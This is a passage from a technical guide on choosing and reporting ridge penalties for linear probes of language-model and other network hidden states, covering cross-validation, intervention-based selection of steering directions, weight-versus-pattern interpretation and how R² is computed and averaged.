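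Having related samples in both the training and test data can also lower the score. Gao and colleagues repeated their test on CounterFact, a set of true and false statements, keeping all statements about each subject on the same side of the split. Their probe's accuracy at its best layer rose from about 84.3% to 85.8%. The accuracy of xRFM, a nonlinear method, rose from about 82.3% to the same level, so the probe no longer led. The scores may have risen because the set contains both true and false statements about the same subject. When these are split between training and test data, a method that learns to associate a subject with one label would get the opposite statement wrong.

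### The search grid

Without a penalty, a wide probe can be much worse than predicting the mean. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, probed a world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions in a simulated environment. In a pilot, unpenalised probes on its 768-dimensional states had strongly negative R² for some of the quantities. Using the earlier formula for the held-out error of OLS, if noise makes up 30% of a target's variance, R² is about

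1 − 0.3/(1 − 768/n)

This is 0.68 with 10,000 samples, −0.29 with 1,000 and −6.5 with 800. Vakalis fixed the problem by standardising the inputs and choosing λ on a held-out part of the training data.

The candidate penalties should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because the effect of λ/n depends on its size relative to variances that span many orders of magnitude. Gao and colleagues try 100 values, which run from 0.01 to 10,000 when multiplied by the sample size, each about 15% above the last. Feghhi and colleagues try zero and 40 other values, doubling each time from 1/32 to about 17 billion. Doubling the penalty at each step usually gives a fine enough grid. In the earlier example with three directions, the lowest error was 0.200. Halving the best penalty raises the error to 0.203, and doubling it raises the error to 0.207.

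If the best value is at the edge of the grid, a better one may lie beyond it, so the researcher should widen the grid and search again. If the error keeps falling as the penalty grows, the best prediction is close to the mean, and the probe has found little that generalises. If the error instead levels off towards zero penalty, as it did for some of the rat measurements in Kobak and colleagues' study, extending the grid to smaller penalties does not improve the prediction.

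### Cross-validation

One validation set is enough when data is plentiful, but k-fold cross-validation makes better use of a smaller dataset. The researcher divides the training data into k parts, often five or ten, and must keep related samples in the same part. The researcher then fits the model k times with each candidate penalty, leaving out a different part each time, and chooses the penalty with the lowest average error on the left-out parts.

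The chosen penalty's validation score is biased upward, because the best of many noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. An unbiased score requires data that were not used to choose the penalty. When data are too scarce for a separate test set, researchers use nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside one part of the data for testing, and an inner loop chooses λ by cross-validation on the rest. For their larger reading experiment, Feghhi and colleagues used eight outer folds with seven inner folds each. With a single penalty, this takes 56 factorisations for the search and eight for the refits. Each outer fold can choose a different λ, so the final score measures the whole procedure rather than any single probe. They also pooled the predictions from all folds before computing one R², which avoids dividing by the total variation of a small fold.

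Leave-one-out cross-validation treats every sample as its own fold. Ridge regression can do this without any refitting. Let p be the prediction for one sample by a probe that was fitted without it. If that sample joined the training data with p as its target, the probe would not change, because it already predicts p exactly. The fitted values depend linearly on the targets, and a sample's leverage is the rate at which its fitted value moves with its own target. Changing the target from p to its real value y therefore moves the fitted value to p + leverage × (y − p). The residual, y minus the fitted value, is then (1 − leverage) × (y − p), and so

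left-out error = residual/(1 − leverage)

Suppose that a single input takes the values 2, 2 and 1, the targets are 2.5, 2 and 2, and λ = 1, with no intercept. The weight is (5 + 4 + 2)/(9 + 1) = 1.1. The first sample has a fitted value of 2.2, a residual of 0.3 and a leverage of 2²/10 = 0.4, so the shortcut gives a left-out error of 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Refitting without this sample gives a weight of (4 + 2)/(5 + 1) = 1 and a prediction of 2, so the error is also 0.5.

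The leverages are the diagonal entries of H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, and they add up to the effective degrees of freedom. One factorisation of X gives them for every λ. The shortcut also works when a whole group is left out. If r holds the group's residuals and A is the block of H for the group's rows and columns, the left-out errors are (I − A)⁻¹r.

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each leverage with the average leverage:

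GCV error = mean squared training error/(1 − degrees of freedom/n)²

In the example, the leverages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.3, and the training error is 0.313. GCV gives 0.313/0.7² = 0.64, while the exact leave-one-out error is 0.45. The two values are much closer when there are many samples with similar leverages. For OLS, GCV multiplies the training error by 1/(1 − d/n)². This factor closely matched the ratio of held-out to training error in Emneby and colleagues' probe of birth years.

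Many researchers use the Python library scikit-learn, whose RidgeCV class automates the search. By default, it tries penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10, scores them by leave-one-out error with the shortcut, and refits on all the data it receives. This grid is too narrow for most hidden states. Emneby and colleagues, for example, used a penalty of 10,000. Leave-one-out removes only one row at a time, so other frames of the same speaker stay in the training data. To avoid this, the user can pass RidgeCV a list of splits grouped by speaker, and it will run ordinary cross-validation on them.

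### Correlated samples

Both leave-one-out and GCV assume independent samples. In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) calculate how they fail when samples are correlated, for large numbers of inputs and samples. In their main example, the correlation between two samples decays exponentially with the time between them. When the correlation extends over about 100 samples, GCV underestimates the error on independent new data. An older correction, designed for correlated noise but independent inputs, overestimates this error, and neither method reliably finds the best penalty.

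Their own estimator, CorrGCV, multiplies the training error by

S·d₁/(d₁ − d₂)

Here d₁ is the effective degrees of freedom divided by n, and d₂ is an average of squared shrinkage factors, calculated from the correlations between samples. S is the factor by which random variation in the sample increases the effective penalty above λ. For independent samples, d₂ = d₁² and S = 1/(1 − d₁), so the formula reduces to GCV.

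CorrGCV closely matches the true error in simulations, but it requires an estimate of the correlations between samples, and the noise must be correlated in the same way as the inputs. If the noise and input correlations differ, no correction of this kind works without knowing the noise level. A single long recording may allow a good estimate of the correlations. For a collection of separate texts or speakers, grouped splits are simpler and need fewer assumptions.

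Atanasov and colleagues also calculate how much testing on samples close in time to the training data understates the error. If the training samples predict a share ρ of a test sample's variance, the test error is roughly (1 − ρ) times the error on independent data. If the correlation decays by a factor of e over 100 samples, a test sample five steps after the training data has ρ = (e^(−5/100))² ≈ 0.90, so its expected error is about a tenth of the error on independent data. Leaving a gap of 200 samples would reduce ρ to about 0.02.

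### One penalty for all outputs or one for each

The best penalty λ for one direction is the noise variance divided by the squared true weight, so it differs between outputs. Suppose a single input with variance 1 predicts two outputs from 100 samples. Both outputs have noise variance 1, but the true weight is 1 for output A and 0.1 for output B. The best penalty is then 1 for A and 100 for B. The shared penalty that minimises their total error is about 2, because shrinking A's larger weight adds much more error. With this shared penalty, A's error hardly changes, but B's expected held-out R² is 0.0004, compared with 0.0050 under its own best penalty.

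Separate penalties matter most when some outputs are much harder to predict than others. Feghhi and colleagues choose one for every voxel. These choices are noisier than the choice of a shared penalty, because each uses the validation error of a single output rather than the average over all outputs. When outputs have very different variances, that average mostly reflects the outputs with the largest variances, unless the researcher standardises them first.

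For encoding probes, a shared penalty also makes the total explained variance independent of the hidden state's axes, because rotating the axes rotates the predictions in the same way. Separate penalties remove this independence. Decoding targets are usually distinct properties, so separate penalties are the natural choice, though one penalty is often enough for latitude and longitude, which are similarly hard to predict.

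### Refitting, and comparing penalties between papers

The refit uses more samples than the search did, and whether λ should change depends on the objective. If the objective sums the squared errors over samples, λ can stay the same, because the best λ for a direction does not depend on the number of samples. The penalty per sample then falls as the data grow.

Gao and colleagues average the loss over samples, so they have to adjust λ when they refit on the combined training and validation sets. They multiply it by the number of training samples and divide by the number in the combined set. With 2,000 examples, their split gives about 1,280 for training and 320 for validation, so a penalty of 0.01 becomes 0.01 × 1,280/1,600 = 0.008 in the refit. Their objective multiplies the squared weights by λ/2, so the equivalent penalty on the summed loss is 1,280 × 0.01/2 = 6.4 before the refit and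 1,600 × 0.008/2 = 6.4 after it. Without the adjustment, it would have risen to 8.

The papers define the penalty in different ways:

| Source | Loss | Penalty | λ in the summed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn's *Ridge* | sum of squared errors | α times the squared weights | α |
| Atanasov and colleagues | mean squared error | λ times the squared weights | nλ |
| Gao and colleagues | mean logistic loss | λ/2 times the squared weights | nλ/2, for logistic loss only |

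Other linear models in scikit-learn take a parameter C instead, where α corresponds to 1/(2C), so a large C means a weak penalty. The right λ also depends on the units of the inputs. If all inputs are multiplied by 10, λ must be 100 times as large to give the same predictions. Multiplying the target by 10 leaves the best λ unchanged, because the noise and the true weights grow by the same factor.

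Even a converted λ is hard to interpret without the variances of the inputs. Hazenoot and colleagues fix α at 200 in advance and call this penalty strong. With 1,600 training sentences per fold, that is 0.125 per sample. Their inputs are standardised, so the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B have a total variance of 4,096, spread over at most 1,599 directions. The average is about 2.6 per direction. A direction with that variance keeps 95% of its OLS weight, so the penalty is strong only for directions with far less variance than average.

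After the refit, the researcher scores the probe once on the test data. Changing the layer, the pooling or the grid in response to that score would turn the test data into validation data. Hazenoot and colleagues nest their folds carefully, but they had already used cross-validated accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences to choose the wording of the prompt around each sentence. They compared at most nine wordings for each model and topic, so their reported accuracies are probably only slightly too high.

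### RAPTOR, and penalties fixed in advance

RAPTOR applies the whole procedure to yes-or-no properties, such as whether a statement is true or a headline is sarcastic. It uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with a ridge penalty on the weights. Without the penalty, if a linear probe can separate the two classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. This problem does not arise with squared error. Gao and colleagues found perfect separation of the training data in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

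At each layer, they standardise the last-token states and pick λ by validation accuracy, starting from the heaviest penalty and moving to a lighter one only if it does strictly better. This keeps the heavier penalty in a tie, and ties are common because accuracy changes only in steps of one example. After the refit, they divide each weight by its column's standard deviation to get the probe's direction in the original hidden-state space.

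They tested this on six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, six datasets and five random splits. Averaged over all layers, RAPTOR reached 81.85% accuracy, almost the same as xRFM (81.88%), which takes longer to train. The same logistic probe scored 3.52 points lower with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, which is equivalent to scikit-learn's default for logistic regression because their loss is averaged over the n training examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop in accuracy from not tuning the penalty ranged from 0.7 points on statements about cities to 7.4 points on hate speech.

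A fixed penalty can still work well. With α = 200, Hazenoot and colleagues reached 95.1% accuracy on environmental sentences, 0.6 points below a language model fine-tuned for the task. But a good score at one penalty does not show how much higher another would score, and the hate speech result suggests that the difference can be large.

Gao and colleagues also measured how stable the probe's direction is. They refitted each probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the training and validation samples, and averaged the absolute cosine between pairs of directions (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. Any two refits share about 80% of their samples, so directions from independent samples would agree less. The difference between the two classes' mean hidden states was even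 more stable on average, but as a classifier it was about seven points less accurate than RAPTOR.

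## Choosing the penalty when the probe's direction will be interpreted or used to intervene

Gao and colleagues choose RAPTOR's penalty by validation accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide when researchers use the probe's direction to explain or steer a model, because very different weight vectors can predict almost equally well.

### Testing a direction by intervention

Emneby and colleagues test a direction v of unit length with an interchange, which replaces the component along v of a base prompt's hidden state with that of a source prompt's hidden state. For example, if the base state is (3, 1), the source state is (7, 2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the two components are 2.6 and 5.8. The interchange adds their difference, 3.2, times v to the base state, which becomes (4.92, 3.56), and the network continues from there.

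Each prompt for Llama-2-7B is a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next token gives the decade. The 8,000 people were all born between 1900 and 1999. The interchange is at the last token of the name in layer 8, where interventions worked best. The expected decade is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the interchange and the source person's decade.

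The second network is a toy transformer for which the correct output is known exactly. Its training sequences come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. The correct prediction for the next symbol is determined by the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained the transformer, which has four layers and 64-dimensional activations. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for the belief on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols, weighting each sequence by its probability. To steer the network, they made the smallest change to the activations that moved the probe's prediction to a target belief. The intervention loss measures the difference between the network's resulting output and the output that the target belief implies.

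The reference method is Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent on the outcomes of interchanges, not on how well the direction predicts. For the toy model, DAS finds a plane rather than a single direction, because three probabilities that sum to one have two free dimensions.

| Network | Direction | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
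|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The ridge rows show the penalty with the lowest intervention loss. The prediction losses are for the data used to fit the probes. Birth year has a variance of 1 after scaling, so the Llama losses correspond to an R² of 0.93 for OLS, 0.75 for ridge and only 0.31 for the DAS direction, even though it steers best.

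The variances and angles explain why intervening along the OLS direction leaves Llama-2's intervention loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Two randomly chosen people typically differ by √2 standard deviations along any direction, which is about 0.2 for OLS, 2.8 for ridge and 4.1 for DAS. An interchange moves the hidden state by this distance, and the movement along the DAS direction is the distance times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. That movement is about 0.02 for OLS and 2.5 for ridge.

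Directions that have no effect individually could still have an effect in combination. Emneby and colleagues therefore used DAS to search among all combinations of the 100 principal directions with the largest OLS weights in Llama-2. These directions hold 34.8% of the squared weight, and DAS found no direction among their combinations that changed the output. In the toy model, seven directions hold over 99.9% of the OLS probe's squared weight, and the search found no such direction there either.

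### Why held-out error exposes only one of the failures

The OLS probe of Llama-2 has a much larger error on new prompts, which shows that it fitted chance covariances that do not recur there.

In the toy model, the OLS probe also does better on held-out sequences, with an error of 0.00043 compared with 0.0049 for ridge. The symbols determine the belief exactly, so the target contains no noise. Even a tiny covariance between a low-variance direction and the belief can recur in every sample, and when it does, OLS gains accuracy by giving that direction a large weight.

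Suppose, for example, that f and u are independent quantities, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first hidden dimension is f + 0.1u, the second is 0.001u, and the network's output equals the first. OLS recovers f perfectly, even on new data, with the weights 1 and −100, because the second dimension cancels the u in the first. But the smallest change to the hidden activations that raises the prediction by 1 is about (0.0001, −0.01), which changes the output by only about 0.0001.

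With λ/n = 0.01, ridge gives the weights 0.980 and −0.0098. R² falls from 1 to 0.99 because some of u remains in the prediction. The smallest change that raises this prediction by 1 is (1.02, −0.01), and it raises the output by 1.02. OLS predicts better on every sample, so validation would never select this penalty.

Emneby and colleagues do not claim to know where the small covariances in the toy model come from. One direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounts for 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. A variance that small may be mostly rounding error. If so, a regression routine that discards such directions would return a different probe. That probe would probably still fail, because the search over the seven directions with the most weight found nothing that changes the output.

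### What the experiment leaves open

Prediction loss on the fitting data can only rise with λ, so part of its disagreement with intervention loss is a mathematical consequence of the penalty. It is more useful to compare the penalty with the lowest held-out error to the penalty with the lowest intervention loss. For Llama-2, Emneby and colleagues give held-out errors only for OLS and for λ = 10,000. Ordinary cross-validation would have rejected OLS, and it might have chosen a penalty that steers almost as well as 10,000. The toy model gives clearer evidence of a conflict between prediction and intervention, because its held-out error is lower for OLS than for the ridge probe that steers.

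They also chose λ by the same intervention loss that they report, so the reported 7.1 is probably slightly low. But they tried only about a dozen penalties, too few to explain the drop from 13.7. The similarity to DAS is more convincing. The ridge weights were fit without the intervention results, yet their direction was within 26.3° of the one DAS found. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

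All the language-model evidence comes from one property in one model. Even DAS leaves about half of the original intervention loss, so a single direction at this layer only partially controls the answer. Interchanges are also an imperfect test, because a component taken from the model's hidden state for one real person may never naturally occur with the rest of the base state. The theory behind the experiment explains how OLS goes wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge finds a direction the network uses, because that direction may itself have low variance.

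### The case for OLS in steering

*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) recommends the opposite choice. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues trained a network to compress molecules, written as strings of symbols, into 256 numbers and reconstruct them. They then fitted linear probes for chemical properties, moved 50 molecules along each OLS direction and decoded the results. Six properties rose steadily along their directions, including the number of heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms, polar surface area and lipophilicity (the tendency to dissolve in fat).

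They compared OLS with ridge as predictors, both on the raw properties and on the residuals, the part of each property that simple string statistics such as length cannot predict. These are their R² values for some of the properties:

| Property | OLS, raw | Ridge, raw | OLS, residual | Ridge, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.655 | 0.769 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.797 | 0.844 | 0.686 | 0.755 |
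| Polar surface area | 0.806 | 0.867 | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Rotatable bonds | 0.691 | 0.764 | 0.475 | 0.596 |
| Spiro atoms (shared by two rings) | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.073 | 0.091 |
| Mean of 14 properties | 0.707 | 0.741 | 0.564 | 0.625 |

Ridge predicted every property better than OLS did. When ridge was applied to three versions of the network, the version in the table again had the highest mean raw R², at 0.740 against 0.678 and 0.629. Elabid and colleagues still prefer OLS for steering, because the penalty can shrink or rotate the weight vector. They did not steer with a ridge direction, so their tables compare only predictions.

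The penalty can hardly explain the difference in R². The training set has 635,522 molecules, or about 2,480 per dimension. Fitting noise adds error to OLS predictions equal to roughly d/n of the noise variance, where d/n is 256/635,522, or 0.0004. If both probes used the full training set, even a perfect penalty could therefore raise R² by no more than about 0.0004, but the mean reported gain is 0.034. For one of the other two networks, the OLS and ridge scores on the raw properties differ by less than 0.005 throughout. The larger gains probably come from another difference between the two sets of fits.

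For the same reason, ridge would barely have rotated these directions. The largest penalty that Elabid and colleagues list for their ridge searches is 1,000, or 0.0016 per sample. Their inputs are standardised, so the average variance per direction is 1. At that penalty, even a direction with a variance of 0.01 keeps 86% of its OLS weight. By contrast, Emneby and colleagues had about two prompts per dimension and used a penalty of 1.25 per sample.

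The two findings are compatible. OLS directions can work for steering when samples are plentiful and few low-variance directions distort the fit. The size of the change also matters. Elabid and colleagues moved molecules by up to 150 units regardless of the natural spread along the direction, whereas an interchange along a low-variance direction is necessarily small. But their argument against ridge assumes that the OLS vector is the right starting point, and OLS itself rotates the vector of covariances with the target when it divides each covariance by a variance.

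### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists had met a similar problem when they read brain maps from decoder weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a decoder's weights from its activation pattern. The decoder multiplies the measurements by its weights to estimate a signal. The activation pattern shows how strongly each measurement changes when the signal changes.

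Their simplest example has two sensors. The first measures the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second measures only the disturbance. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The signal's pattern is (1, 0), because the second sensor doesn't measure the signal. The largest weight can even be on a sensor that contains no signal. In another example, two classes differ only in their mean on the first sensor, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The best decoder gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with the first sensor, 0.04 with the second and 0.92 with the weighted sum.

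To convert weights into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues regress each measurement on the decoder's output. This is an encoding probe with the decoder's prediction as its only feature. For hidden states with covariance matrix Σ and a probe with weights w, it gives

pattern = Σw/(variance of the probe's output).

For a single target, the denominator changes only the length. With centred data, Σ is XᵀX/n and the OLS weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so

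Σw = (XᵀX/n)(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀy/n,

which is the covariance of each hidden dimension with the target. The OLS pattern can therefore be computed without fitting a probe. In the example with f and u, the weights are (1, −100), but the covariances with f are 1 and 0, so the pattern points along the one dimension that affects the output.

A ridge probe's weight on a principal direction is the covariance divided by (variance + λ/n). Multiplying it by the variance gives the covariance times the shrinkage factor. The two extremes are then:

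| | λ near zero | Very large λ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, up to length | covariance/variance | covariance |
| Pattern, up to length | covariance | covariance × variance |

So as λ grows, the ridge weights turn from the OLS direction towards the OLS pattern. The pattern of a heavily penalised probe tilts towards high-variance directions, so it is safer to compute the covariances between the activations and the target directly than to transform such a probe.

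Haufe and colleagues tested how much a penalty helps by simulating 100 datasets, each with 64 sensors and 1,000 samples, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a disturbance 60% and other noise 30%. The weights of an unpenalised logistic classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. A ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation raised this to 0.76, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99 with or without a penalty. The covariances between the sensors and the target recovered the pattern equally well. Using correlations with the target instead gave only 0.87, because a correlation shrinks wherever a disturbance adds variance. A researcher who standardises the hidden states for the fit should therefore compute the pattern from the original columns.

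The difference is also large in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights and pattern of 150 classification probes. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe was fitted five times, to different folds of the data. The median cosine between a probe's two least similar fits was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen when comparing weights, but 0.99 for both models when comparing patterns.

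### Difference of means for two-class labels

Suppose the target is 1 for a share π of the samples and 0 for the rest. Its covariance with the hidden states is then

π(1 − π) × (mean hidden state of class 1 − mean hidden state of class 0).

The OLS pattern, the difference of class means and the ridge weights in the limit of large λ all point in this direction. Researchers who steer with the difference of means are therefore using the direction of a ridge probe with a very large λ.

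How far to go towards that extreme is an empirical question. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared 14 directions lying between a nearly unpenalised classifier and the difference of means. They add λ to the within-class covariance matrix, while ridge on a two-class label adds λ/n to the total covariance matrix. The two matrices differ only by variance along the difference of means. This difference changes the solution's length but not its direction, so their λ corresponds to λ/n here, apart from a negligible factor. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per hidden dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

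They tested truthfulness and sentiment in these two models and in Qwen3.5-9B. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state. The effect is how much the model's preference shifts towards the true answer or towards positive words. Since a larger push always changes more, they compare directions at the same side effect, measured by how much the next-token predictions on neutral sentences change. This table gives the effect relative to that of the difference of means:

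| Concept and model | λ/n = τ | 10τ | 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Classification on held-out texts was best at a penalty of τ or 3τ. At those penalties, a random positive example scored above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. Steering was best between 10τ and 316τ. The best penalty was larger for steering than for classification in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This is stronger evidence than the Llama-2 experiment gave that the best penalty for prediction can be too small for steering, because the classification scores come from held-out data.

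It is less certain whether an intermediate penalty beats the difference of means. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one held-out set and gained 27 to 56% over the difference of means on another. When they used the same texts for probing and steering, the gain fell to 31% in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models. For truthfulness, no direction from an intermediate penalty was clearly better in the main experiment.

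An intermediate penalty can help when the difference of means contains large irrelevant components. In Gemma, the difference of means includes a large component that neither separates the classes nor steers the model. In Llama-2, one direction has a variance of 25,570, and its chance covariance with the class labels could add a similar component to the probe at very large λ. This may be why steering got worse again above λ = 10,000.

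The best multiple of the average variance τ does not carry over between models. In Llama-2, the single direction with variance 25,570 adds 6.2 to the average over 4,096 dimensions. The best penalty for that model, 1.25 per sample, is therefore at most 0.2τ, far below the 10τ to 316τ that Sadeghi and Becker found. The experiments also differ in their targets and interventions, but one direction with very large variance is enough to make the average variance a poor unit for λ.

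### Which penalty to report

For prediction, the penalty with the lowest cross-validated error is the one to report, along with λ/n, the effective degrees of freedom and the test R².

Interpreting a probe for a single target doesn't require a penalty. The researcher can report the covariance of the hidden states with the target, or the difference of means for two classes, along with the test R² of a probe tuned for prediction. If that R² is near zero, the reported pattern may be mostly noise. The covariance also includes the patterns of any other properties correlated with the target. For several targets at once, Haufe and colleagues multiply ΣW by the inverse covariance matrix of the probe's outputs to account for correlations between those outputs.

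Some software automatically converts a tuned decoder's weights into a pattern. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends choosing the decoder's λ by cross-validation before converting its weights, and using the converted weights only for interpretation. The conversion doesn't ensure that these weights predict the measurements well, so an encoding probe needs its own fit and penalty.

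For intervention, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by its effect on the network's output. This takes three separate sets of samples:

1. On the first set, fit ridge probes over a wide logarithmic grid of penalties. Add the covariance direction as the limit of large λ, and scale every direction to unit length.
2. On the second set, intervene with each direction and pick the penalty with the lowest intervention loss. If the intervention adds a push of adjustable strength, compare the directions at equal side effects.
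3. On the third set, measure the chosen direction once. Compare it with no intervention, a random direction, the covariance direction and the probe tuned for prediction.

The search takes more compute than cross-validation because the network has to run again for every direction. It is still feasible, since a dozen penalties and 400 pairs of prompts take 4,800 short runs. The report should include the intervention loss at every penalty, since a flat curve means the exact choice hardly matters. It should also include the held-out R² of the chosen probe, which may be well below the best.

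Some properties have no known correct effect on the output, so there is no intervention loss to minimise. For these properties, a researcher can show how the direction changes over a range of penalties, but has no basis for saying which of the resulting directions, if any, the network uses.

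## Measuring how much variance a probe explains

When a probe is fitted with a penalty, its held-out R² is only roughly the share of variance it explains. The value also depends on the test samples and on how the software averages over outputs, so the same encoding probe can score 0.37 or 0.90.

### Definitions that differ under a penalty

Suppose that the target equals the single input, y = x, with variance 1 and no noise. At λ/n = 1 the weight is 1/(1 + 1), so the probe predicts 0.5x. Three common measures of fit then disagree:

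| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − squared error/total variation | 1 − 0.25/1 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the predictions/variance of the target | 0.25/1 | 0.25 |
| Squared correlation of predictions and target | 1² | 1 |

For OLS, all three measures are equal on the training data, though they can differ on unseen data. Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain that OLS errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the target's variance is the sum of the prediction and error variances. This does not hold for ridge regression. In the example, the error is also 0.5x, so it correlates perfectly with the prediction. Their variances add up to only 0.5, and twice the covariance between the prediction and the error accounts for the other 0.5. For a shrinkage factor k, the three measures are 2k − k², k² and 1, so even a light penalty with k = 0.9 gives 0.99, 0.81 and 1.

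Strictly speaking, only the variance ratio is a share of variance, but it is a poor score because it does not depend on whether the predictions are right. Random numbers with the same variance as the target get a ratio of 1. The squared correlation does not depend on the scale or sign of the predictions. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score* has targets 1, 2 and 3 and predictions 3, 2 and 1. The variance ratio and the squared correlation are both 1, while 1 − error/total is −3. Dupré la Tour and colleagues prefer 1 − error/total because it is more general, and it is the one to report. A researcher who cares only about the order of the samples can add the correlation.

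The library also has an "explained variance score", which replaces the squared error with the variance of the errors and so ignores a constant offset. Predictions of 2, 3 and 4 for targets of 1, 2 and 3 get an explained variance score of 1 and an R² of −0.5. Such offsets are common when the test samples come from a group absent from the probe's training data.

### What a negative score means

Whether R² is negative depends on which constant prediction the probe is compared with. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines the score by comparing the probe with a model that ignores the inputs and predicts the mean of the same n training targets. Because that mean has sampling error, this model's expected squared error is (n + 1)/n times the target's variance. Most software instead compares the probe with the mean of the test targets, which isn't available during training.

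The training and test means of the target are almost equal when thousands of samples are split at random, but they may be far apart when the test set is a held-out group. Suppose the training targets average 0, the test group has targets 9, 10 and 11, and the probe predicts 9.5 for all three. Its squared errors sum to 2.75. The squared deviations of the test targets sum to 2 around their own mean and 302 around the training mean, so R² is −0.38 when computed with the test mean and 0.99 when computed with the training mean.

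Averaging R² over small folds causes a similar problem. If one fold has targets 0 and 1, another has targets 0 and 10, and every prediction is off by 1, their R² values are −3 and 0.96, which average −1.02. Pooling the four predictions and computing one R² gives 0.94.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that a negative score is often, though not always, a sign of overfitting. With a heavy enough penalty, any ridge probe simply predicts the training mean, so if the penalty was chosen from a wide grid, R² should not be far below zero on test samples of the same kind as the training samples. If it is, the test samples probably differ from the training samples, or the validation data were too few or too closely related to the training data to choose a good penalty.

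### Averaging over outputs

An encoding probe has one R² for every hidden dimension. Suppose three dimensions have variances of 1000, 1 and 1 and R² values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The plain average of the R² values is 0.37. Weighting each R² by its dimension's variance gives 900.2/1002 = 0.90. This weighted average equals the R² computed from the squared errors and variances summed over all dimensions.

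By default, scikit-learn returns the plain average of the scores for each output, while the option "variance_weighted" weights each score by that output's variance. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge*, the regression object's score method has used the plain average since version 0.23, so scores from older code may not be comparable. Shen and colleagues define UV as the residual sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares, which could mean either version. With 768 outputs, it is the weighted version if both sums run over all dimensions, and the plain version if the ratio is computed for each dimension and then averaged.

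The plain average of R² across dimensions depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 1000 and 1, R² values of 0.9 and 0.1, and uncorrelated errors. The plain average is 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each new dimension a variance of 500.5 and a mean squared error of 50.45, which raises the plain average to 0.90 even though the hidden states and predictions contain the same information. The variance-weighted average is 0.90 in both cases.

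Variances this unequal do occur in transformers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations, which are exceptionally large values in a few hidden dimensions, as pervasive in large language models. It traces them to a feed-forward block that produces them whenever one particular number in its input is large enough (or, in some models, small enough). Changing the architecture may not remove them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) studied models with 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate protected channel for their answer. Training recreated the outlier inside that channel, in a fixed dimension at the start token.

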